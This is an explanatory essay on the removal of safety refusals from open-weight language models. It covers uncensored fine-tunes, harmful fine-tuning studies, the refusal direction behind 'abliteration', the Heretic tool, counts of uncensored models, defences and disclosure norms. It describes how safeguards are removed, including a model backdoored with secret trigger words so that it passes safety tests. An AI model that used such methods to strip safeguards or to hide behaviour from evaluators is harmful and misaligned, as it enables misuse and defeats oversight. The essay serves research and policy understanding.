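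Anyone with a suitable graphics card could also check the benefit by running bloc97's notebook and comparing two perplexity scores, even if those scores overstated how well the methods worked. Publishing the formula seemed harmless, so nobody had a reason to withhold the details that later proved who had done what.

Safety findings often lack all three advantages. A weakness in a model's refusals is harder to measure than perplexity, and reporting it mainly creates work for the developer. Publishing full instructions for removing the safeguards would prove who found the weakness, but would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

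These advantages may not fully explain why the hobbyists got credit. Bloc97 and emozilla wrote a conference paper that cited the Reddit posts, which alone would have made them easy to cite. Kaiokendev was not an author of that paper but got credit from Meta within days, because someone told the team about the blog post in time. Calling the post concurrent work also let Meta credit it without giving up its own claim to the idea.

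Longer context windows matter for safety testing, for much the same reason quantized copies do. Within months of Llama's release, people were having conversations with it several times longer than its official limit, and tests that stopped at that limit could not show how it behaved in those longer conversations.

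## Refusal removal, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023, the developer Eric Hartford uploaded WizardLM-13B-Uncensored to Hugging Face. That October, academic researchers measured how little fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's safeguards. In April 2024, other researchers reported the refusal direction, and within weeks hobbyists were using it to make a new kind of uncensored model.

Hobbyists may have been the first to discover that refusals are a thin layer of a model's behavior, or they may have only applied what researchers had already discovered. The answer depends on what each release and each paper showed.

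### Models that never learned to refuse

WizardLM was a version of Meta's first Llama that researchers had fine-tuned to follow complicated instructions. Its training data included some refusals and short lectures on ethics. According to Ollama's *Uncensored version of Wizard LM model*, Hartford removed the answers that moralised and trained Llama on the rest. The change log in Hugging Face's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (2023) shows that Hartford was working on the model's files by 9 May.

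Meta had trained the first Llama to continue text, not to refuse harmful requests, so WizardLM's refusals came from the fine-tuning data. Hartford had therefore prevented a safeguard from forming rather than removed one that Meta put in. Ollama describes Hartford's model as "based on Llama 2", a later family whose chat versions did have safety training, but that cannot be right because the model was uploaded in May and Llama 2 came out in July.

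The release still suggested that models learn to refuse from examples, and that a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse. The same year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues added refusals instead. They fine-tuned the first Llama on ordinary instructions mixed with examples of refusals and got a safer model. Hartford's users could see that the uncensored model complied with their requests, but measuring how much the missing refusals contributed would have required training two copies, one with refusals in the data and one without, and giving both the same requests.

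Hartford wanted a model with no built-in alignment, "so that alignment (of any sort) can be added separately", according to Hugging Face's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, a copy of the description of a larger version. This treats safety behaviour as a part that people can add or leave out. Later research gave the idea some support, but for Hartford it was a design goal, not a finding. In July, Thompson (2023) reported on the new uncensored chatbots in The New York Times and quoted Hartford: "This is about ownership and control." News readers could therefore have known about such models three months before the academic papers came out.

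### How easily fine-tuning weakens safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a company's finished safeguards would survive fine-tuning, which Hartford's model could not show. They used a small chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without seeing the weights. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

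Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 per cent for Llama 2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The companies had used thousands or millions of examples to build the safeguards. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

More surprisingly, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the user did not intend it to. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and Llama 2's from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage to both models. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely than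 others to get a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to be harmless. Their experiments did not establish which explanation was right.

Hobbyists routinely fine-tuned models on data like Alpaca, and could have found this by comparing how a model responded to a list of harmful requests before and after the training. But they mostly tested for capability, as they did with quantized copies.

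Qi and colleagues also showed how a modified model could pass a safety check it ought to fail. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave well unless a request contained a few secret words. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2 per cent without the words, not much higher than the original model's, and 63.3 per cent with them. Someone who runs a standard safety test on a fine-tuned model downloaded from a stranger could be misled in the same way.

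### The refusal direction

These experiments showed that a model's refusals are easy to remove, but not what changes inside the model when that happens. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso had begun to study this in Llama 2 in 2023, advised by Nina Panickssery, who had first proposed looking for a direction that corresponds to refusal. They first tried to trace which components produced a refusal. This gave them a rough outline of a mechanism but taught them little, so they turned to the simpler idea of a direction.

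Arditi, Obeso and colleagues announced the result on 27 April 2024 in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed in June and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

A model's internal activity at a given layer is a list of thousands of numbers. If there were only two, you could plot them as a point on a map and measure how far north-east it lay. A direction in the full list is likewise a fixed set of proportions between the numbers, and the activity at any moment lies some distance along it. On average, the activity lies further along the refusal direction when the model reads a harmful request than when it reads a harmless one.

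That difference alone would prove little, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary. So the researchers tested whether moving the activity either way along the direction changed what the model did. They used 13 open chat models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Chinese company 01.AI, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

The researchers first gave each model 100 harmful requests. The models refused nearly all of them when unaltered, but far fewer with the direction suppressed. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Nonsense would also lack those phrases, so they used a separate safety model to check whether the answers were harmful, and many were.

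They then added the direction while the models read 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one of Google's models declined, saying yoga could be dangerous. This half of the test matters because almost any serious damage to a model might stop it refusing, but random damage would be unlikely to make it write fluent refusals to harmless requests.

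Suppressing the direction left most models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning about the same. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The largest model in each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects of requests that models refuse.

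The refusal direction also helped to explain why certain strings of apparent gibberish, added to a harmful request, make a model comply. Other people had discovered these strings, and the researchers had not used them to find the direction. In a small Qwen model, one such string strongly suppressed the direction, while a random string of the same length did not. Parts of the model that normally attended to the harmful request attended to the gibberish instead. This was only one string and one model, but it is some evidence that the direction helps explain how refusal works, as well as providing a way to remove it.

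Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof, warned that larger or future models might work differently, and did not claim to know what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* does not claim to be the first work to remove refusals. It says it was "already widely known that safety guardrails can be cheaply fine-tuned away", and cites academic work from 2023. Its new finding for safety was that one simple pattern controlled refusals in models from four companies. This suggests that the weakness came from how the whole industry trained its models, not from one developer's mistake.

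The day after the post appeared, the researchers responded to a discussion in the comments by adding a section that separated their contribution from earlier work. Zou and colleagues, whose paper Theia Vogel had drawn on for repeng, had already shown that adding a "harmfulness" direction made one model refuse harmless requests somewhat more often. In January 2024, Vogel had also shown hobbyists that a happiness vector could turn a refusal into an answer. Neither had shown that suppressing a single direction would stop refusals across many models.

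Arditi signed the paper as "Independent", but the discovery is better described as professional research by someone without a permanent job than as a hobbyist's work. Two funds paid for the work, Arditi was taking part in a research training programme, and the established researcher Neel Nanda supervised the project.

### How abliteration got its name

Before the full paper came out, a hobbyist using the pseudonym FailSpy on Hugging Face applied the method to Meta's new Llama 3 models and published the modified versions. Hugging Face's *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, the description of one of them, credits the April post for the method and recommends reading it. FailSpy admitted to not having tested the model extensively and asked users to report any quirks. Featherless' *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3* (2024) dates the third version of a smaller model to 20 May, just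 over three weeks after the post.

FailSpy made up the word "abliterated" by combining "ablate", the researchers' term for removing a feature, with "obliterate". According to the explanation preserved in Hugging Face's *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, the name was also meant to distinguish these models from "uncensored" fine-tunes like Hartford's. The distinction is useful because Hartford trained a model on selected data, while FailSpy edited the weights of a finished one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminals' use of uncensored models, still separates the two kinds. FailSpy did have some connection to Hartford, having released an earlier version under the name Cognitive Computations, the Hugging Face account that now hosts Hartford's models.

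Editing the weights was also the researchers' idea, which the April post attributes to Arditi. FailSpy mostly suggested next steps, such as using the method to strengthen or weaken other behaviors. FailSpy wrote that the third version also "seems to have induced fewer hallucinations" than the second, but did not measure this.

Other hobbyists found that removing refusals had side effects and tried to repair them. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), an academic paper, describes NeuralDaredevil-8B, a merge of several Llama 3 models. Its maker removed the model's refusals, then trained it further to recover the lost performance. Arditi and colleagues had found little loss in the models they tested. NeuralDaredevil-8B adds an example of a merged model that did lose performance, though one example doesn't show how common such losses are.

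FailSpy described the abliterated Llama as having "no new or changed behaviour in any other respect". Two years later, Fafuła (2026), an independent researcher, tested this kind of claim in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* by giving models a series of decisions unrelated to refusal. The original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so any change in the abliterated copies had to be a side effect. The copies did make different decisions. An abliterated Gemma model also expressed less confidence than its original, while an abliterated Qwen model expressed more.

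Fafuła's pilot study compared two models that had been quantized with different software, and its main finding disappeared once Fafuła corrected this. Another community model came with an outdated template that garbled the prompts. A user who downloads an abliterated model and notices odd behavior usually can't tell whether it comes from faults like these or from the removal of refusals.

Academic papers now use "abliteration" in their titles. The practice has also grown, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing safeguards by various methods.

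### Is one direction enough?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing one direction is enough to stop most refusals of harmful requests. That direction was one of many that would have worked. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports whole regions of directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The paper calls these regions cones. A cone contains every direction you can make by mixing a few basic directions, all at right angles to each other, in positive amounts. All the models tested had cones with up to five basic directions.

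Later research also partly clarified what the original direction represents. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one signal for whether a request is harmful and a separate one for whether to refuse it. When someone tricks a model into answering a harmful request, the harmfulness signal may still be present. Separate signals would reconcile two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Zou and colleagues found that gibberish strings barely affected a model's harmfulness signal, while Arditi and colleagues found that such a string suppressed the refusal direction. A company running its own model might then be able to monitor the harmfulness signal and catch harmful requests that the model failed to refuse.

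Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question leaves out essential information or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different.

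However, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a rule or asked for more information. Suppressing directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. The models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, so an abliterated model can still refuse requests for reasons other than safety.

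These papers correct the explanation that Arditi and colleagues gave, since refusal has more internal structure than one direction. But they don't overturn the main experimental result that intervening on one direction can disable most of the refusal behavior that matters for safety.

### Demonstrating, measuring and explaining

Hartford's release has a clear claim to priority because it was public and dated five months before the paper by Qi and colleagues, but it showed only that a model trained without refusals seldom refuses. The claim that refusals are a thin layer is about models that lose the effects of earlier safety training, and the dated evidence for that comes from the academic papers of 2023. A hobbyist could have fine-tuned the refusals out of Llama 2's chat version that summer, before any of those papers, and some may well have done so. Even that would not have shown how thin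 the layer was, which depends on how much training it takes to remove the refusals. Qi and colleagues measured this by training on 10, 50 and 100 examples and comparing the results with the original model's.

Hobbyists did more than apply researchers' discoveries. FailSpy did mainly that, and said so, but Hartford's model came before the papers. Academic experiments established what someone could do to a safety-trained model, and the uncensored releases added evidence that many people wanted to do it and would share the results. A regulator needs both facts to estimate how long an open model's safeguards will last after release.

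Hobbyists contributed much less to the explanation. Researchers came up with the idea that refusal corresponds to a direction, ran the two-way test on 13 models, and did the later work on cones and separate signals. This work took time, a range of models and careful comparisons, but not always vast resources. Fafuła's study suggests that people outside institutions can do some of it too.

### What developers could do about it

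Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and OpenAI could change both its model and its fine-tuning service. Meta could not change copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

Qi and colleagues suggested that open-source developers build training software that mixes examples of refusals into the data by default. When they tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent. That was still far above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning, and doubling the number of examples did not help further. The approach would reduce accidental damage, but people who want an uncensored model would switch it off.

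Developers can also try to make the next model harder to abliterate. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to explain their refusals instead of apologizing briefly. After abliteration, these models' refusal rates fell by at most 10 per cent, while those of ordinary models fell by 70 to 80 per cent, possibly because a reasoned refusal depends on more of the model's activity than a stock phrase does, so suppressing a single direction removes less of it.

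Later results were more modest. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) simulated abliteration during training so that the model learned to stay safe after it. This reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered after abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent. In November 2026, *INSEP* (2026) proposed a defence that makes the refusal direction inseparable.

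A defence against abliteration may not protect a model from the harmful fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues studied, and someone with the weights can try both attacks.

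## Uncensored models at scale, 2025 to 2026

FailSpy, who made abliterated models in 2024, could turn a research post into code. By March 2026, more than a thousand Hugging Face accounts had published uncensored models, and many of the account owners did not need that skill. The security company 10a Labs counted these models in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026. The count gives a fair idea of how far the hobbyists' methods have spread, but it is harder to establish what harm the models have done and what anyone has learned from them.

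### Counting the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific producers had published. It found 17,727 repositories, the folders in which users publish models and data. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and reject the irrelevant ones, which made up 30 per cent. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them in formats that run on ordinary computers. The remaining 725 were merges and datasets.

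Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. If one in ten of the supposed originals was something else, the true figure would be nearer 3,100. The search also relied on what uploaders wrote, so it would have missed an uncensored model with a neutral name and description, and it counted models that were less uncensored than their makers claimed. In an earlier survey that 10a Labs cites, modified models complied with only 74 per cent of unsafe requests. The census also leaves out other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Some of these errors raise the total and others lower it, and there is no way to tell which are larger.

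Uncensored models are mostly made by one group of people and copied by another. Of at least 1,055 producers, 61 per cent had published only one model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies and takes requests in public. Uncensored models make up 80 per cent of its output and 74 per cent of the output of Triangle104, the second-largest copier, which chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. Another account belongs to a student who has uploaded more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were copies of uncensored ones.

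On average, each original had 2.4 copies, so deleting the original seldom makes a model unavailable. Triangle104's account disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs does not explain who removed the account, but argues that the same models survive in other people's copies. It also calls the copiers the supply bottleneck, where a few removals would have the most effect. That effect might not last, because quantizing a model is routine and someone else could take over.

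### What Heretic changed

In November 2025, models made with a new tool called Heretic began to appear on Hugging Face. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, had automated the removal of refusals and released the program for free. 10a Labs found no Heretic models from October and 132 from November, more than half of that month's originals. Producers had released about 89 originals a month on average over the previous 22 months. They released about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

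The two averages make the jump look sharper than it was. The earlier period begins in January 2024, before Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction, so it includes months when far fewer people knew how to make such models. By November 2025, producers were already making about 106 originals a month without Heretic. In early 2026, Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of new originals. If that share held for the whole later period, other methods produced about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average of 89.

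On these figures, Heretic accounts for roughly three quarters of the increase. The real share could be lower, because some Heretic users would otherwise have used another method. It could also be higher, because no particular tool is named for 38 per cent of all originals in the census, and some of those may have been made with Heretic.

Heretic itself is arguably more of a safety-relevant finding than any of the models made with it. Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that undoing safety training takes few examples and little money, but developers could still hope that the skill required would limit how many modified models were made. Heretic largely removed that obstacle. Weidmann demonstrated this by building a tool that people used, and 10a Labs measured the result.

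### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. The largest group, 37 per cent, were general chatbots. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

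There was no class for harmless applications, so a program for writing erotic stories counts as ambiguous at best. The "malicious" class was also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The census lists 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the malicious applications did something else.

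These counts of published code don't measure harm. An application on GitHub may be unfinished, or its author may be the only person who ever ran it. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. But a competent criminal has little reason to publish an attack tool under a searchable name, so the most harmful uses may not be on GitHub. To measure harm, someone would have to find the victims and estimate what the attackers could have done with an ordinary model or without one.

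Download figures have the same weakness. ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for more than 6,000 models whose publishers had labelled them with words such as "abliterated". One person may download a model many times, and the count doesn't show what anyone did with the models. As a security vendor, ThreatDown also has a commercial interest in high counts.

Programmers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic appeared, which suggests that the supply of models did not drive it. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Of the applications' descriptions, 43 per cent mention Ollama and only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

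The choice of models fits this explanation. Eric Hartford's Dolphin family, which Ollama offers in its own library, is used in 30 per cent of the applications. The account huihui-ai had published 192 uncensored models of its own, which other people had copied about 1,800 times, but only 109 applications, or 7 per cent, use its models. A programmer needs one uncensored model that is easy to install, so a few hundred more each month make little difference. The timing is weaker evidence, because 10a Labs did not compare these applications with other AI projects on GitHub, which may have grown just as fast for other reasons.

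By this time businesses were also supplying uncensored models. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford, and hobbyists and other repackagers then made 73 copies of it. Venice.ai also sells access to a model altered with Heretic. Because hobbyists and businesses use each other's work, the census totals don't measure the output of hobbyists alone.

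### Modified models as specimens

Researchers have found that they can study what happens to safety training after release by comparing modified models from the internet with the originals. The makers of these models mostly did not have this use in mind.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with two popular versions of each that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. They gave every model the same 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and used a separate program to classify each reply as toxic or not, with toxic meaning abusive towards people because of characteristics such as race or religion.

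An uncensored version of Llama 2 gave toxic replies 10 per cent of the time, against 6.3 per cent for Meta's chat model. But an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 2 hardly differed from its original, at 0.8 per cent against 0.6. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the two makers may have used different training data. That explanation fits fine-tuning better than abliteration, which edits the weights directly. Removing a model's refusals may simply not teach it to be abusive. The uncensored Llama's rate was also close to the 9.2 per cent for Llama 2 before Meta trained it for chat, so the fine-tuning may only have undone the effect of that training.

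The more useful results came from models not advertised as uncensored. One fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3 gave toxic replies 10 per cent of the time, as often as the uncensored Llama, compared with 3.5 per cent for Phi-3 itself. The rate was 2.4 per cent for a version of Gemma made for customer support and 1.1 per cent for the original Gemma. Hawkins and colleagues also did their own fine-tuning, training all six chat models on Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. The toxicity rate rose by 2.5 to 7.7 percentage points in five models and did not rise in Llama 2.

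Qi and colleagues had shown in controlled experiments that harmless training data can weaken safety training. Hawkins and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect in models that people download. None of the 12 community models came with safety test results, so their users had no warning, and the makers may not have known either.

### Refusals that came back

A second example came from a company, Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. It had fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to stop refusing questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. Perplexity tested the result with a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship.

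In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't need a list of questions. Their program writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as a claim to remember the full list of forbidden topics, and the model continues by naming some topics. For each new topic, the program has the model write six requests about it and checks whether the model refuses at least half of them. Refused topics become the starting points for the next round.

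The program was first tested on Tulu 3, an open model whose public training data made it possible to check the answers. It found 30 of the 36 kinds of request the model had been trained to refuse, while asking the model for a list found 28. The program made more of a difference with DeepSeek's model, where asking for a list missed the political topics.

Rager and colleagues ran the program on Perplexity's model at full precision and found no sign of the old political refusals. An 8-bit copy of the same model refused ten groups of topics that the full version would discuss. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full version described the protests, while the copy responded that it could not answer. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company's own service had been running the 8-bit version. Perplexity had corrected the problem by 8 April 2025.

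The fine-tuning had apparently hidden the refusals without erasing them, and quantization, which rounds the weights, was enough to bring them back. Kadadekar's tests, by contrast, had mostly shown quantization weakening refusals. This case involves only one model, and its refusals were political and unrelated to preventing harm. But most people who use uncensored models run quantized copies made by third parties, and anyone who asked such a copy the right question could have noticed the same effect.

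### When a label covers different changes

In August 2026 Glen Messenger of Google Cloud used community models to test a scanner that looks for altered safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, explains that in a safety-trained model, internal activity usually differs clearly between harmful and harmless requests. The scanner runs 16 pairs of requests for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It then finds the direction that separates the two groups and computes

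separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and σ measures how widely the requests are scattered around those averages. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5.

Messenger scanned 14 models, including two abliterated ones and three uncensored fine-tunes. Two Dolphin models failed, scoring well below the threshold. An abliterated Llama narrowly failed with 3.33, but an abliterated Gemma passed with 4.54. Their makers had used the word "abliterated" for two procedures that leave different traces. DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama, scored 5.45 and would have looked safe, yet it complied with 97 per cent of harmful requests in a separate test. An unmodified model from Mistral failed with 1.39 and complied with 95 per cent.

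The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when the limits for each model were set using the other 13. Messenger proposes a second check that compares a suspect model's direction with the original's. Under the paper's rule, a similarity above 0.8 is acceptable. The abliterated Gemma scored 0.84, so it would pass, and it is unclear how reliably this check would catch such a model.

Messenger could have made all the altered models in-house, but a researcher who uses one method to make every test model learns only whether the scanner detects that method. DarkIdol exposed a weakness because its maker had used a different method. The researchers made the findings, though, using material the model makers supplied.

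The makers could help more by keeping better records. Hawkins and colleagues could only guess at the reason for their Gemma result because they did not know exactly what data or techniques had gone into the community models. In the census, 21 per cent of originals come with no indication of how their makers removed the refusals. Recording the method, the settings and a before-and-after test would take about an hour and make many of these uploads usable as evidence.

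### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to a copy of its policy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reproduces a clause that lets the company act against other content as machine learning develops. Users can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

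Much depends on what "designed" means. An abliterated model will write malicious code if asked, but so will some unaltered models, and the person who removed the refusals may have wanted help writing a novel. GitHub addresses a similar problem in its policy on synthetic media and AI tools by judging a project in context, including how its makers market it.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model whose name described it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that it was a version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had found the unmodified model's safeguards easy to bypass. The same user's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, though users must accept conditions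 before downloading it.

The name may not explain why Hugging Face removed one model and left others, because Stokel-Walker also found a GLM-5.3 model from another account that was still available with the description "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked about the difference in treatment. If the company does base removals on names and descriptions, uploaders can avoid them by choosing blander wording, which would also hide their models from researchers who search by keyword.

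Hugging Face has had its own reasons to value models that don't refuse. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the company's network. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, recounts that the company first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to The Stack, the models' safeguards hindered the work, and the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that unrestricted open-weight models were vital for defence. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that everybody needs access to abliterated ones. Hugging Face is also not a neutral judge of the value of the models it hosts.

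### Weidmann and Arditi

Weidmann calls what Heretic removes "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine". In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The census does not confirm this, since it classed three quarters of the applications as ambiguous and did not survey people about what they wanted the models for.

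Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Weidmann also compares AI to a search engine. The comparison works for plain facts, which people could often look up anyway, but less well for a model that has lost its refusals and still cheerfully encourages the user, which a search engine does not do. In the same report, Samuel Hunter of the US counterterrorism research centre NCITE describes abliterated models praising the user's idea of building a bomb, and worries about what such encouragement might do to someone with no other company. Hunter still sees a legitimate use for modified models in simulating possible terrorist attacks for the police.

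Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi would like researchers to seek a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with almost no limits, so that people could customise a model without removing every safeguard. A security team might then get a model that analyses malware but still refuses to help plan a bombing. Abliteration is a poor tool for this because it suppresses most safety refusals at once. A more selective tool would suit people who want to remove only some safeguards, but nobody could make people who want to remove them all use it.

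Weidmann and Arditi disagree more about who should bear the risk than about the facts. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but thinks this differs from distributing uncensored models freely to everyone. Heretic has made that difference smaller, since making an uncensored model now takes little more skill than downloading one. Large models are an exception because altering them still takes expensive hardware, so removing a hosted uncensored copy of GLM-5.3 may limit access more than removing a copy of a model that fits on a laptop. Restricting downloads of such large models could be a compromise if Hugging Face checked who was requesting them, and researchers would still be able to study them.

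Hugging Face may soon make these decisions under a new owner. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, reports a promise to keep the platform open to all models and to rival hardware. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, and that Hugging Face would remain independent.

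## How findings are disclosed

Weidmann released Heretic to everyone at once. In software security, someone who finds a way around a product's protections usually tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Researchers and software companies argued for years before they settled on this practice, which works because the maker can fix the product. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies people have already downloaded, so it is less clear what hobbyists should do when they find a weakness in such a model.

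### How software security settled the question

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and waited for a fix. From 1988 a clearing house called CERT checked such reports, alerted the vendors and published the details only once a fix was ready. The security expert Schneier (2001) recalled in his newsletter that this gave vendors little reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish.

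In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, describe hackers writing there alongside people with NASA email addresses. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, expected publicity to force vendors to act. When the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool in 1997 that copied scrambled passwords out of Windows NT, Microsoft denied that there was a security flaw. But by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of the hackers it had fought. Goerzen and Coleman's full study, *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), treats open publication as one of the main ways hackers won acceptance as professionals.

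Publishing flaws also helped criminals. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) accused the security community of arming the people who wrote five recent computer worms. Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre and had an obvious interest in fewer flaws being made public, but the evidence was good. All five worms attacked flaws for which people had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and file names. Culp added that administrators can protect their systems with a patch and don't need instructions for the attack.

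Schneier replied a month later that vendors dismissed vague warnings as unreal and warnings without working code as theoretical, so only full details made them act. But he accepted much of Culp's case. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems, and thought it irresponsible to hand out attack tools that anyone could use. The hacker group NMRC adopted Microsoft's insult as a slogan in *A Step Towards Information Anarchy*, though even that essay criticized a researcher whose irresponsible releases gave vendors an argument against disclosure.

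Fixed deadlines turned out to be a workable compromise. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, unless a fix is about to arrive. In that case, the vendor can get a grace period of up to 14 days, and the team publishes the details by day 120 at the latest. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,867 of 1,927 flaws within the deadline or the grace period. An amateur may not get such quick results, because some vendors prioritize Project Zero's reports over those without a deadline.

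Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google Project Zero now publishes the name of the product and the date its 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). In November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January.

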